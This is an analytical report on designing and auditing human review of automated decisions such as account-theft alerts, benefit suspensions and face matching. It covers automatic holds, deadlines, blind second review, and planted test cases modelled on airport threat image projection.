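### From the decision to whoever acts on it

A correct decision can still be applied to the wrong person, as happened at Sainsbury's. Whoever carries it out needs to know whom it concerns, what to do, and what would show that they have the wrong person. Shop staff need a picture from that day and an instruction not to proceed if the person's clothes or name don't match. They should receive nothing until the review is finished. In London, officers on the street tried to stop people while the control room was still discussing them.

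For accounts, the software should block future log-ins and also end the thief's open session, because blocking log-ins doesn't remove someone who is already inside. If a reviewer later reverses the decision, the reversal has to reach every system the block reached, including any other service that received the warning.

### Where the regulators agree

All three regulators want reviewers to understand the system, have real power to overrule it and know about automation bias. The table uses the March 2025 draft for the Dutch position. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version in similar terms, including manageable workloads and genuine authority to override.

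| Design choice | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | AESIA | EDPS | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to override | Yes, without punishment for mistakes | Yes | Yes, stated in the task description | Case studies |
| Judging without the system's answer | Occasional test | Not covered | Periodic test | Experiments: less overreliance, lower acceptance |
| Presentation of risk | Neutral, with context | Adapted to the user | With confidence scores | Scores influence people; no test of colour cited |
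| Facts from outside the system | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Individual cases |
| Second reviewer | Optional teamwork | For remote biometric identification | Independent, for serious decisions | Experiments on influence; no direct test cited |
| Workload limit | Enough time, no figure | Not covered | Quota per shift, no figure | Attention falls over long sessions; no test of quotas cited |
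| Rotation | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | None cited |
| Power to halt the system | Not covered | Yes | Yes, without reprisal | None cited |
| Rule for unanswered alerts | None | None | None | None cited |

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. Without a limit on workload, that advice could lead to the rubber-stamping it is meant to prevent. The regulators also differ on planted test cases. AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, because they could cause real errors in live use, whereas the other two regulators accept them in live work under certain conditions.

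### A specification for stolen accounts

Suppose the log-in service has 106 alerts a day, of which 6 are thefts, and 20 hours of review time. Its checkpoint could work as follows.

1. **Trigger.** Software checks the travel record and the list of company VPNs before it raises an alert. It also sends a case to review if the account's history is too short or contradictory for a meaningful score.
2. **Reviewer.** The alert goes to a randomly chosen member of a trained team who has had no earlier dealings with the customer.
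3. **Screen.** The reviewer first sees the device, place, time, recent account changes and a list of what nobody has checked. After the reviewer records a provisional answer, the score appears as a frequency, in a neutral colour. The software keeps both the provisional and the final answer.
4. **Contact.** If the facts don't settle the case, the reviewer contacts the customer through a number registered well before the log-in. A missing reply is not enough for a block.
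5. **Options.** The reviewer can clear the log-in, ask for an identity check, propose a block or refer the case to a specialist. Each choice needs a short reason that mentions a fact other than the score.
6. **Second review.** Another reviewer judges every proposed block, mixed with an equal number of cleared cases, without seeing the first answer. A block requires two confirmations, and a disagreement leads to an identity check.
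7. **Workload.** Reviews fill at most 80% of the team's time. Reviewers do nothing else during a session, and the service sets the length of sessions from its own data on when accuracy falls.
8. **Deadline.** Halfway to the deadline, an unanswered alert goes to an on-call reviewer. After the deadline the customer has to pass an identity check, and the alert stays open.
9. **Execution.** The blocking command works only after the software has recorded both confirmations. It applies to one account number and ends all open sessions. The customer receives the reason and a way to reach a person who can lift the block.
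10. **Protection.** Managers examine confirmed and cleared alerts equally often and set no target for either. Any reviewer can ask the on-call manager to suspend a faulty detection rule, without having to prove the fault first.

At five minutes each, the first reviews take just under nine hours. With the error rates used above, the first reviewers would propose about 25 blocks, so the second reviewers would see about 50 cases and need a little over four hours. That makes 13 hours, which leaves three for phone calls within the team's limit of 16.

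If the reviewers' errors are independent, the service would wrongly block about 4 owners a day, compared with 20 if one reviewer decided alone. It would block 4.9 of the 6 thefts instead of 5.4, and about 22 customers would have to prove their identity because the reviewers disagreed. If the second reviewers learned the first answer and followed it half the time, the service would wrongly block 12 owners a day.

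## Can access be cut first and reviewed afterwards?

While an alert is waiting for review, an intruder can keep using the account. Suspending access first prevents this, but it also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. Whether it is justified depends on how much harm an intruder could do before the review and how much the suspension would harm an innocent person.

### How much time does a reviewer have?

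The best measurements come from attacks on company networks. An intruder usually starts with one employee's computer or password and then moves to other machines or more powerful accounts. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, calls the time this takes "breakout time". In 2025 it averaged 29 minutes in the criminal intrusions the company observed, and the fastest took 27 seconds. *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026), an announcement by its competitor ReliaQuest, gives an average of 34 minutes, down from 48 the year before.

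Damage can follow breakout quickly. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access. The fastest quarter of the intrusions that Palo Alto Networks investigated reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (KBI.Media, 2026).

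People often respond more slowly than that. ReliaQuest says that organisations can contain a threat within 4 minutes with automation, but need up to 16 hours by hand. The company sells the automation, and "up to" describes the slowest manual responses. Its 2024 figure, an average of 6.3 hours without automation, is more useful. Even that is far too slow to stop an intruder who needs half an hour.

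Some intruders move slowly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated. The median for espionage was 122 days, so an hour's delay would rarely matter there. But some criminals break in only to pass the access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A reviewer looking at a fresh alert can't easily tell which kind of intruder caused it.

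MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues for locking some accounts before anyone reviews the alert. One such alert is for credential dumping, where an intruder copies password data from a computer's memory. If someone from the IT department has logged in to that computer remotely, the copy may include credentials for an account with much wider access. Employees almost never set off this alert by accident. Yet many organisations send it to a security team, which checks it, declares an incident and waits while other departments discuss the response. This can take days. MalwareTech would have software disconnect the computer and lock the account immediately, because staff can reverse both steps but can't reverse a ransomware attack.

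MalwareTech doubts that AI explains the speed of attacks, because breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared, and wrote in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. But in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but did so faster and more cheaply. For now, their tools are also noisy and easy to detect. This favours automatic holds, since an early alert is of little use if nobody acts on it for six hours.

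### From a risk score to a disabled account

Microsoft's Entra can respond to a high risk score without waiting for staff. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* recommends requiring further proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, when a log-in has medium or high risk. A user who passes gets in, and the software closes the alert. If the account itself is at high risk, the user must prove their identity and then change the password. For users without passwords, Entra ends all open sessions and makes them log in again.

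Ending sessions matters because some intruders steal session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. A stolen cookie may let them in without the password.

An organisation can also choose to block risky users outright. Microsoft warns that this sometimes stops legitimate users and prefers to let people clear the risk themselves. The block lasts until someone addresses the risk, with no deadline for doing so, according to *Identity Protection Policies* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

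Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, combines signals from email, devices and accounts into a single incident, works out which accounts and devices the intruder controls, and restricts them. It can disable an account everywhere, block it only on protected devices, or isolate a computer for a limited time. Microsoft puts the precision of the detectors behind these actions at 99% or higher, based on its own production data.

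The security team can undo every action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* tells staff to re-enable a disabled account after they have dealt with the risk and finished the investigation. A person therefore decides when the hold ends, and the hold lasts longer if the investigation is slow.

### Holds on the wrong people

In August 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began suspending Child Benefit payments to families when travel records suggested they had left the country. It suspended 23,794 claims before making enquiries. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reports in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the claimants were eligible. At most 41% of the suspensions were therefore correct.

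The travel records included flights that families had booked but not taken. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family did not travel after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that families in Northern Ireland also came under suspicion after travelling through Dublin.

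HMRC already held payroll tax records that could have exposed many of these errors by showing that a parent was still working in the UK. In a 2024 pilot, it checked these records early on. The national version dropped that early check (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*), but HMRC later restored it.

HMRC also deemed some claimants to have left the country because they had not answered letters, calls or other contacts. These were the 5,600 cases still open in January 2026, when HMRC had found only 1,109 claimants non-compliant, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). By the time The Detail reported that the scheme would resume, the number found ineligible had risen to about 9,600 and only 500 cases were unresolved. As many as 5,100 of the 9,600 may therefore be people who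 had not replied by January. Many of them probably had emigrated, but a parent who is in hospital or has moved house may not answer a letter either.

HMRC estimated that the scheme had a return of 14 to 1, when the government usually expects at least 3 to 1 from such schemes, according to NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). But HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it took on average to restart a payment, so it didn't know how long eligible families had gone without their money.

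A different failure affected Entra customers over the Easter weekend of 2025. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some users' session tokens by mistake. The next day, administrators found accounts blocked over supposedly leaked credentials. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reports that the administrator who wrote it was locked out while Microsoft's service status page showed no problem. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that many organisations had the same experience, including one that reported about half a dozen blocked accounts.

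These false alerts all came at once. A detector that is right 99% of the time over a year can still be wrong about nearly everyone on the day something breaks, and it may lock out the people who are supposed to review the alerts.

### Comparing the harm of waiting with the harm of a hold

Let *p* be the precision of the alerts. Let *H* be the harm that an intruder does between the alert and the review, and *C* the harm that a hold does to a rightful owner over the same period. As with the blocking rule in the first section, acting first does less expected harm when

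*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the log-in example, 9 of 1,009 alerts were correct. If a wrongful hold costs the owner $20, *H* must exceed 1,000 / 9 × $20, or about $2,200. If half of the alerts are correct, *H* only has to exceed $20. The last column of the table uses a *C* of $2,000, which a self-employed driver might lose if they can't work for two weeks.

| Share of alerts that are correct | *H* must exceed, if *C* is $20 | *H* must exceed, if *C* is $2,000 |
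|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (log-in example) | $2,222 | $222,222 |
| 41% (Child Benefit, at most) | $29 | $2,878 |
| 50% | $20 | $2,000 |
| 99% (Microsoft's figure) | $0.20 | $20 |

Credential dumping is clearly a case where access can be cut before review. The alerts are rarely false, and an employee who is locked out loses perhaps an hour's work, while the company could lose its whole network if it waits for a review.

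For the log-in alerts, the answer depends on how fast the reviewers are, and faster review reduces both *H* and *C*. Suppose a thief would take $5,000 and succeeds before a ten-minute review ends in 30% of cases. *H* is then $1,500, and the service should wait. If nobody looks at the alert until morning, *H* is close to $5,000, but *C* also rises because the hold lasts until morning. A hold is then better only if *C* stays below $45.

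Waiting costs little with Child Benefit. According to the NAO, £270 million of fraud and error is 2.0% of spending, and 6.9 million families receive the benefit, which implies an average of about £150 per family every four weeks. If HMRC had written first and given people four weeks to answer, it would have risked about £150 for each ineligible claim, and it might have recovered some of that money. With at most 41% of the alerts correct, stopping payments first is better only if a wrongful four-week suspension does a family less than about £100 of harm. A family that goes without £150 for a month and then has to prove that it never emigrated could easily suffer more than that.

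The formula adds up the harms as if one person bore them all. That is nearly true of an employer that locks a work account. It pays for the idle hour and would also pay for the ransomware, so it has good reason to estimate *C* honestly. A platform or a tax authority doesn't have that reason, because a wrongful hold harms someone else. Uber's temporary suspensions, for example, took income from drivers. Such an organisation can easily count only a $20 call to customer service as *C* and leave out the rent that the affected person couldn't pay.

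An average also hides the few people to whom a hold does severe harm, such as someone who can't pay for medicine that evening. *p* can fall if people learn how to set off alerts, because they can then lock out others. A favourable result doesn't make a hold lawful. If the hold's effects are serious enough, the organisation still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Further proof of identity as a middle course

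The service can ask all 1,009 customers for a second proof of identity and hold only the accounts of those who fail. Suppose 97% of rightful owners and 5% of thieves pass. About 30 owners and between eight and nine thieves then fail, so precision among the held accounts is 22%. At a *C* of $20, *H* has to exceed only about $70, compared with $2,200 if the service blocked all 1,009. Reviewers also have 39 cases to check instead of 1,009.

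The 97% is an assumption, but a high pass rate is plausible because the request reaches people while they are trying to log in.

At a 5% pass rate, a thief gets through about every two days, and a determined one may have a better chance. Kutscher describes criminal groups that phone a company's IT help desk to get around the second proof.

A request for further verification also suspends access for anyone who can't answer it. Entra blocks users who haven't registered a second verification method until an administrator intervenes. A traveller whose phone has been stolen is in the same position. The service should review these customers' cases first, because they can't restore their own access.

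### What makes a hold defensible?

Automatic defence can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, as Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in a blog post described in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one employee's account does well on most of these criteria, but a rule that stops payments to 23,794 families does badly on reach and impact. HMRC also made that rule less predictable by removing the payroll check.

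An organisation should know an alert's precision before letting the alert trigger a hold. Entra has a report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without enforcing it. Reviewers can examine those cases for a few weeks and count how many were real. If the detector or its data changes, they have to start the count again. Similarly, the results of HMRC's pilot could not show how well a national scheme would work if it left out one of the pilot's checks.

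The hold should then restrict only what the suspected intruder could misuse. A bank can stop payments to new recipients but still let the rent go out. A platform that suspects a driver of inflating fares can withhold the disputed fares and let the driver keep working. Microsoft's option of blocking an account only on protected devices applies the same principle.

The organisation needs to tell the person about the hold when it starts, through a channel that a thief is unlikely to control. The notice should state what is restricted, why, until when, and how to get the restriction lifted. One of the people whose payments HMRC suspended was a mother in Belfast who had taken a short trip to Italy. She learned from a letter that her payments had already stopped.

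Every hold also needs a deadline, enforced by the software. Its length should depend on what the person is losing. An hour may be too long for a driver on a busy evening, while a week may be acceptable for a loyalty card. If the deadline passes without a review, the hold should normally end, because otherwise the organisation would benefit from understaffing its reviews. If ending the hold could cause irreversible harm, a named manager should have to renew it at each deadline and record a reason.

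| Case | First measure | If nobody reviews it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff account with signs of credential dumping | Lock the account and disconnect the computer | The hold continues only if a named manager renews it |
| Customer who fails the second proof of identity | Stop payments to new recipients | The customer can clear the hold with a different identity check |
| Driver suspected of inflating fares | Withhold the disputed fares | The platform pays the fares |
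| Benefit claim that conflicts with travel records | No hold; write to the family | Payments continue |

A missing reply can justify trying to reach the person again or looking for other evidence, such as payroll records, but not making a lasting decision.

Some people can't wait for a review, even one with a short deadline. Microsoft recommends keeping emergency administrator accounts that the automatic policies don't cover, so that someone can still get in if a faulty policy locks out everybody else. Such an account would be valuable to a thief, so every use should alert several people at once. Customers need a phone line where staff can confirm their identity without relying on the locked account, then unlock part of it, for instance to allow one payment to a pharmacy. Someone has to answer that line whenever the software can impose a hold. If the reviewers in the Entra case had worked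 only on weekdays, an account locked on Easter Saturday could have stayed locked until Tuesday.

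## How can an organisation show that its reviews work?

A bank can put deadlines, second reviews and a staffed phone line in its manual and still lock out customers whose alerts nobody read. The manual doesn't show whether this happens. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company says a manager checks its accounts every month. Auditing standards describe how to test whether such checks take place and catch errors.

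### Suitable design and actual operation

For companies listed in the United States, these standards come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). *AS 2201* distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control is suitably designed if it would catch serious errors when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way. Uber Eats' list of five permitted considerations was a design fault, while in the Amsterdam case Uber could not prove that it had followed its protocol.

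Auditors can test how a control operates by asking staff about it, observing them, inspecting records or repeating the control themselves. The standard lists these methods from the weakest evidence to the strongest, and asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works.

A reviewer at the log-in checkpoint may sincerely tell an auditor that everyone consults the travel record, but confidence is a poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, and their confidence hardly varied between tasks although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Observation is better, but reviewers will probably consult the travel record while an auditor is sitting next to them. Records of past reviews can show whether they also opened it when no auditor was there. These records can't show whether the reviewers drew the right conclusion, which an organisation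 can test only by repeating the review. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, yet they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had.

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. In its example, the financial controller at each branch of a company compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year every month, investigates large differences and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor selects some of these reviews, repeats the analysis using the information the controller had and compares the results. To test the review of a log-in alert, the auditor would decide the case from the facts the reviewer had before looking at the reviewer's decision.

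Several other points in the alert apply to access decisions too:

- Auditors can't infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a month without complaints may mean that the software was right, or that customers gave up.
- If a review relies on a computer-generated report, auditors must also test the report. Careful reviewers will confirm false alerts if the travel record stopped updating on Tuesday.
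- Inspectors criticised audit firms that tested some of a company's locations and applied the results to the others without checking that they worked the same way. A chain of shops shouldn't judge all its stores by the best-run one.

Under AS 2201, tests that cover a longer period provide more evidence, and auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. A control can be effective even if staff sometimes deviate from it. Organisations decide separately how many errors are acceptable. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, tells them to document their target accuracy and tolerance in the test plan. They should do this before the test, because afterwards managers can call almost any result acceptable.

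In one respect, access decisions are harder to audit than accounts, because an auditor can recalculate a sum but may never learn whether a flagged login came from the customer.

### What each review should leave behind

Auditors can inspect or repeat a review only if it leaves a record. A log of overrides isn't enough because it omits the confirmed alerts, after which people lost their access. The table shows a fuller record, with invented entries for the Lisbon log-in.

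| Field | Example | What it can prove | Can staff recover it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and version | Score 92, threshold 90, detector version 4.1 | Why the alert arose, and whether errors increased after an update | Only if the old version and its data still exist |
| What the reviewer saw | Copy of the screen, in the order the facts appeared | Whether the reviewer could have noticed an error | No |
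| Times | Alert 00:04, opened 00:31, decided 00:37 | Whether the review came before any block, and whether there was time to read the file | Partly, from software logs |
| Decision | Reviewer 7: "theft" before seeing the score, "cleared" at the end | Who decided, and whether the answer changed during the review | The final answer usually, the provisional one no |
| Reasons | "Customer flew to Lisbon yesterday" | Which fact other than the score settled the case | No |
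| Action taken | None, account left open | Whether the system carried out the decision, and on the right account | Usually for accounts, rarely in a shop |
| Later outcome | Customer confirmed the trip two days later | Whether the decision was right | Staff can only add it later |

The most important field to capture at the time of review is what the reviewer saw. The customer's file changes afterwards, so opening it six months later shows a different screen. Royce Priem made this point in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website. He added that staff can't reconstruct later whether intervention was still possible unless it was recorded at the time. If the software had blocked the Lisbon account at 00:30, clearing it at 00:37 would not have prevented the block. The record therefore needs separate times for the decision and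 the action.

Reviewers also have to record their reasons when they make the decision. A reviewer who already knows that a log-in was a theft can easily remember having been suspicious, even if they weren't. The software should lock the entry once the reviewer submits it and record any corrections separately.

The field that records the later outcome is the most likely to mislead, because customers report thefts more reliably than wrongful blocks. The number of successful appeals is therefore only a minimum count of wrongful blocks. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, recommends that organisations fix the process as well as the individual cases when their decisions are repeatedly overturned on appeal.

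A missing entry can make a whole case useless as evidence, as the store notes from the New Zealand supermarket trial showed. The software can prevent this by refusing to close a case until every field except the outcome has an entry. If a vendor supplies the software, DLA Piper suggests using the contract to settle which logs the buyer will receive and whether they are enough to reconstruct a decision.

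Reviewers can rubber-stamp decisions and still leave a complete record. For example, a reviewer can leave a file open for six minutes while doing something else, then copy a fact from the screen into the box for reasons.

### Twenty rejections in a thousand alerts

The override rate, which many organisations would start with because it is easy to count, does not show how many false alerts reviewers missed. If reviewers examine 1,000 alerts, correctly reject 20 and confirm the other 980, the override rate is 2% regardless of how many of those 980 were false.

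| | If 20 alerts were false | If 300 alerts were false |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| False alerts caught | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 300 (under 7%) |
| Confirmed alerts that were wrong | 0 of 980 | 280 of 980 (29%) |
| Wrong alerts expected among 200 confirmed ones | 0 | About 57 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the software's measured error rate. If 30% of the software's alerts are wrong and reviewers reject only 2% of them, the reviewers are missing most of the errors. Matching rates wouldn't prove that the reviews work, though, because reviewers may have rejected the wrong alerts. The organisation also has to measure the software's error rate before it can make the comparison.

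A *blind second review* can measure the errors directly. The organisation gives a random sample of confirmed alerts to people who don't know the first reviewer's answer. A sample is enough because the purpose is to measure how often the process fails, rather than to safeguard each case as in the previous sections. With 300 false alerts, accurate second reviewers would find about 57 wrong confirmations in a sample of 200. With 20 false alerts, they would find none.

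A sample of confirmed alerts can contain no errors even when some of the alerts were wrong. If 1.5% were wrong, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1.5% when a sample of 200 contains no errors. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. At that rate, about 15 of 980 confirmed alerts would have wrongly cost someone their access, and the reviewers would have caught only 20 of 35 false alerts, or 57%.

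Finding a serious failure takes much less work than showing that reviews work. If 29% of confirmed alerts are wrong, a sample of ten will contain at least one wrong alert 97% of the time. Similarly, AS 2201 says that auditors usually need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers can therefore learn a lot from a small test that takes only an afternoon.

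Second reviewers also make mistakes. The volunteers in Maryland who judged difficult pairs of faces without a label recognised 81% of mismatched pairs but wrongly rejected 30% of matching ones. If people like them checked 200 correctly confirmed alerts, they would reject about 60. That is more than the 57 errors that accurate reviewers would find in the bad case, so the organisation would wrongly conclude that the original reviewers were failing.

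It should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to look for stronger evidence, such as a call to the customer or a flight booking. If such evidence doesn't exist, it can correct the total. Let *d* be the share of confirmed alerts that the second reviewers reject. As before, let *C* be the share of false alerts they catch and *M* the share of correct alerts they wrongly reject. The estimated share of confirmed alerts that were wrong is

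(*d* − *M*) / (*C* − *M*).

In the bad case, the Maryland volunteers would reject about 89 of the 200 alerts, so *d* is 0.445. With *C* at 0.81 and *M* at 0.30, the formula gives 28%, close to the true 29%. In practice the estimate would be less precise, because *C* and *M* come from samples too. Without values for both, an organisation can infer little about who was wrong from the number of disagreements.

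*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping. The 280 wrong decisions would be among these cases. Auditors often concentrate on overrides because overrides look like exceptions. The sample should come from all confirmed alerts, including those for which the reviewer wrote a convincing reason.

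### Fictional threats in real luggage

A second review can find a team's errors, but someone still has to establish the truth in each case. With *planted test cases*, the organisation already knows the right answers, and it mixes them with real cases to see how reviewers handle them. Airports have done this for many years.

In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag. An airport security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the officer examines the scan again without it. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag. The software records whether the officer found each fictional item, and the share found is the officer's hit rate.

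The tests also counteract the tendency to miss rare targets, because officers might otherwise never see a bomb. This complicates the measurement, since officers who regularly see fictional bombs may be more alert than they would be without the tests.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well the scores measure ability. They analysed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a fictional item. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags.

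Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher hit rates on the fictional items found it more often. A hit rate one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half, which would take an officer's chance from 79% to about 85%. However, hit rates were higher for fictional items than for smuggled ones. The scores can therefore help an airport compare officers or follow a trend, but an officer who finds 90% of the fictional items probably won't find 90% of real ones.

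One officer's score also depends on luck, because some pictures are much harder than others. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

The airport's data fitted this formula well. In the earlier years, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. About 200 would give 0.82, and about 400 would give 0.90. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training. Over the whole study, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 tests per officer in half a year.

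The tests also became less informative. As hit rates rose above 90%, officers' scores moved closer together, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had got better at the job or had got to know the pictures. The two picture libraries together held about 2,000 images, with four views of each object, so they contained at most about 500 objects. An average officer took 345 tests in half a year and would have seen each object about once every nine months. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

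Some test images also look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 test images. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags. Officers who learn to look for such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

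The airport's system had no usable data on false alarms. An officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect hit rate, although the delays would soon have made this obvious. Systems that show complete images of prepared bags can include harmless bags and measure both missed threats and false alarms.

### Planting false alerts among real ones

Airports plant fake threats because officers might overlook real ones. At a checkpoint meant to protect people from being wrongly blocked, the organisation should plant false alerts and count how many the reviewers reject.

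Suppose the log-in team receives 50 planted false alerts in three months and rejects 45, a measured catch rate of 90%. By Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty of a percentage, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The team may therefore be missing anywhere from about one false alert in 25 to one in five. This result is enough to rule out a catch rate of 7%, but the sample is too small to show whether a new screen raised the rate from 88% to 91%.

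It makes more sense to judge the team than to rank its members, because a score for one person would be much less certain. If ten reviewers share the 50 cases, each gets five, and a reviewer who gets all five right could still have a true catch rate of 57%. If the airport's figure of 214 tests applied to a team of five, the service would have to plant nearly six test cases a day among its 106 real alerts.

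The team should receive planted thefts as well. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects every alert gets a perfect score. If the second reviewers take the same tests, the two kinds of test case also provide the values of *C* and *M* for the formula above.

Planted cases measure only the errors that their designers thought of. If the designers include travellers and people with new phones but forget customers who changed their name after a wedding, reviewers can score 90% and still lock out all the customers with changed names. A blind second review of real cases can reveal that gap, so an organisation needs both methods.

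#### If reviewers recognise the tests

A test customer with no history before last week is easy to recognise. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, had to solve a similar problem when it began sending mock cases to its own analysts. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), the laboratory first studied how real evidence arrived and moved through each section, so that the mock cases would look the same. It now uses mock cases in work ranging from drug analysis to fingerprints, in addition to the annual tests it needs for accreditation.

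Those annual tests are usually open, meaning that analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that open tests differ from everyday cases in their packaging and paperwork, and that analysts may behave differently when they take one, so the results may overstate their accuracy. The same would probably happen if a bank announced that the next ten alerts were a test.

The most realistic planted log-ins are old cases whose true outcome is known, with the names and dates changed. The organisation can ask reviewers from time to time which cases they thought were tests. The reviewers' score is more credible if their guesses are no better than chance, but the organisation should discard the results if they can spot the tests.

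A reviewer may also mistake an unusual customer for a test and answer carelessly because nothing seems to be at stake, which can harm a real person. Airport officers have a related problem. They may wrongly assume that a bag is safe after the software indicates that it contains no fictional threat.

#### Keeping real people out of the test

A planted log-in should belong to an invented customer. The software has to intercept the block before it takes effect and reveal the test before the reviewer calls anyone or contacts the police. Test cases also take time away from real customers. At five minutes each, three a day take 15 minutes, which is acceptable on most days but not when the queue is close to its deadline.

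The EDPS checklist allows regular "red team" injections, its term for planted anomalies, only when they don't impair the reviewers' performance or affect individuals. It also calls for organisations to record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. AESIA rules out deliberate errors in live use but suggests them for training and for tests before a system goes live. This avoids nearly all risk to customers, but the test is then open and has the weakness that forensic laboratories found.

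Planting test cases in live work is the better choice for online accounts, because the software can reliably keep a block from taking effect when the case is fictional. In a shop, which has no such safeguard, a planted face match could send employees after a real customer who resembles the picture. Shops should therefore test their staff's face matching with volunteers' photos, away from the shop floor. Testing whether staff approach the right person would require a consenting actor, a short exercise and a supervisor who can stop it.

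### A checklist or an experiment?

Testing reviewers takes more effort than completing a checklist, and regulators haven't decided how much testing they will expect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes both approaches for the EU's AI Act. An inspector could use a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received training". Or the organisation could have its own reviewers monitor the system for a set time and measure how often they notice errors and correctly overrule them.

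A checklist is quick and cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. It is also hard to make complete, because there is always more to ask about reviewers' skills, working hours and training. A study can measure whether reviewers catch errors, but it needs people who know how to design experiments, and its results may not apply elsewhere. Nobody has decided how often to repeat such a study, though a software update or a change of staff could be a reason to do so.

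Some requirements are hard to test. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at the same time, so an experiment may have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. They expect this uncertainty to be worst for small firms without a compliance department.

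They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a study when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The reviewers who confirmed 280 false alerts may have had training, a working reject button and a sensible manual. A checklist is more useful for finding faults that would make a study pointless. If reviewers see only a score, or can't reject an alert, the organisation should fix that before it spends money on testing them.

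Their position paper doesn't compare the two methods in practice. Its objections to experiments are weaker for access decisions than for AI in general. Questions such as whether a customer made a log-in or whether two photos show the same person have right answers, even if finding them takes effort. A bank can test its own reviewers on its own alerts, so the results don't have to apply anywhere else. A sample of second reviews also costs far less than a scientific study of how to explain AI outputs.

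The EDPS checklist shows how a list can lead to measurement. Although the EDPS doesn't intend it as a formal test of compliance, it asks, among other things, whether the organisation

- has indicators such as the error detection rate and the override frequency, and reports them to management
- measures reviewers' average reaction time
- documents how often reviewers disagree with each other
- records and analyses every override
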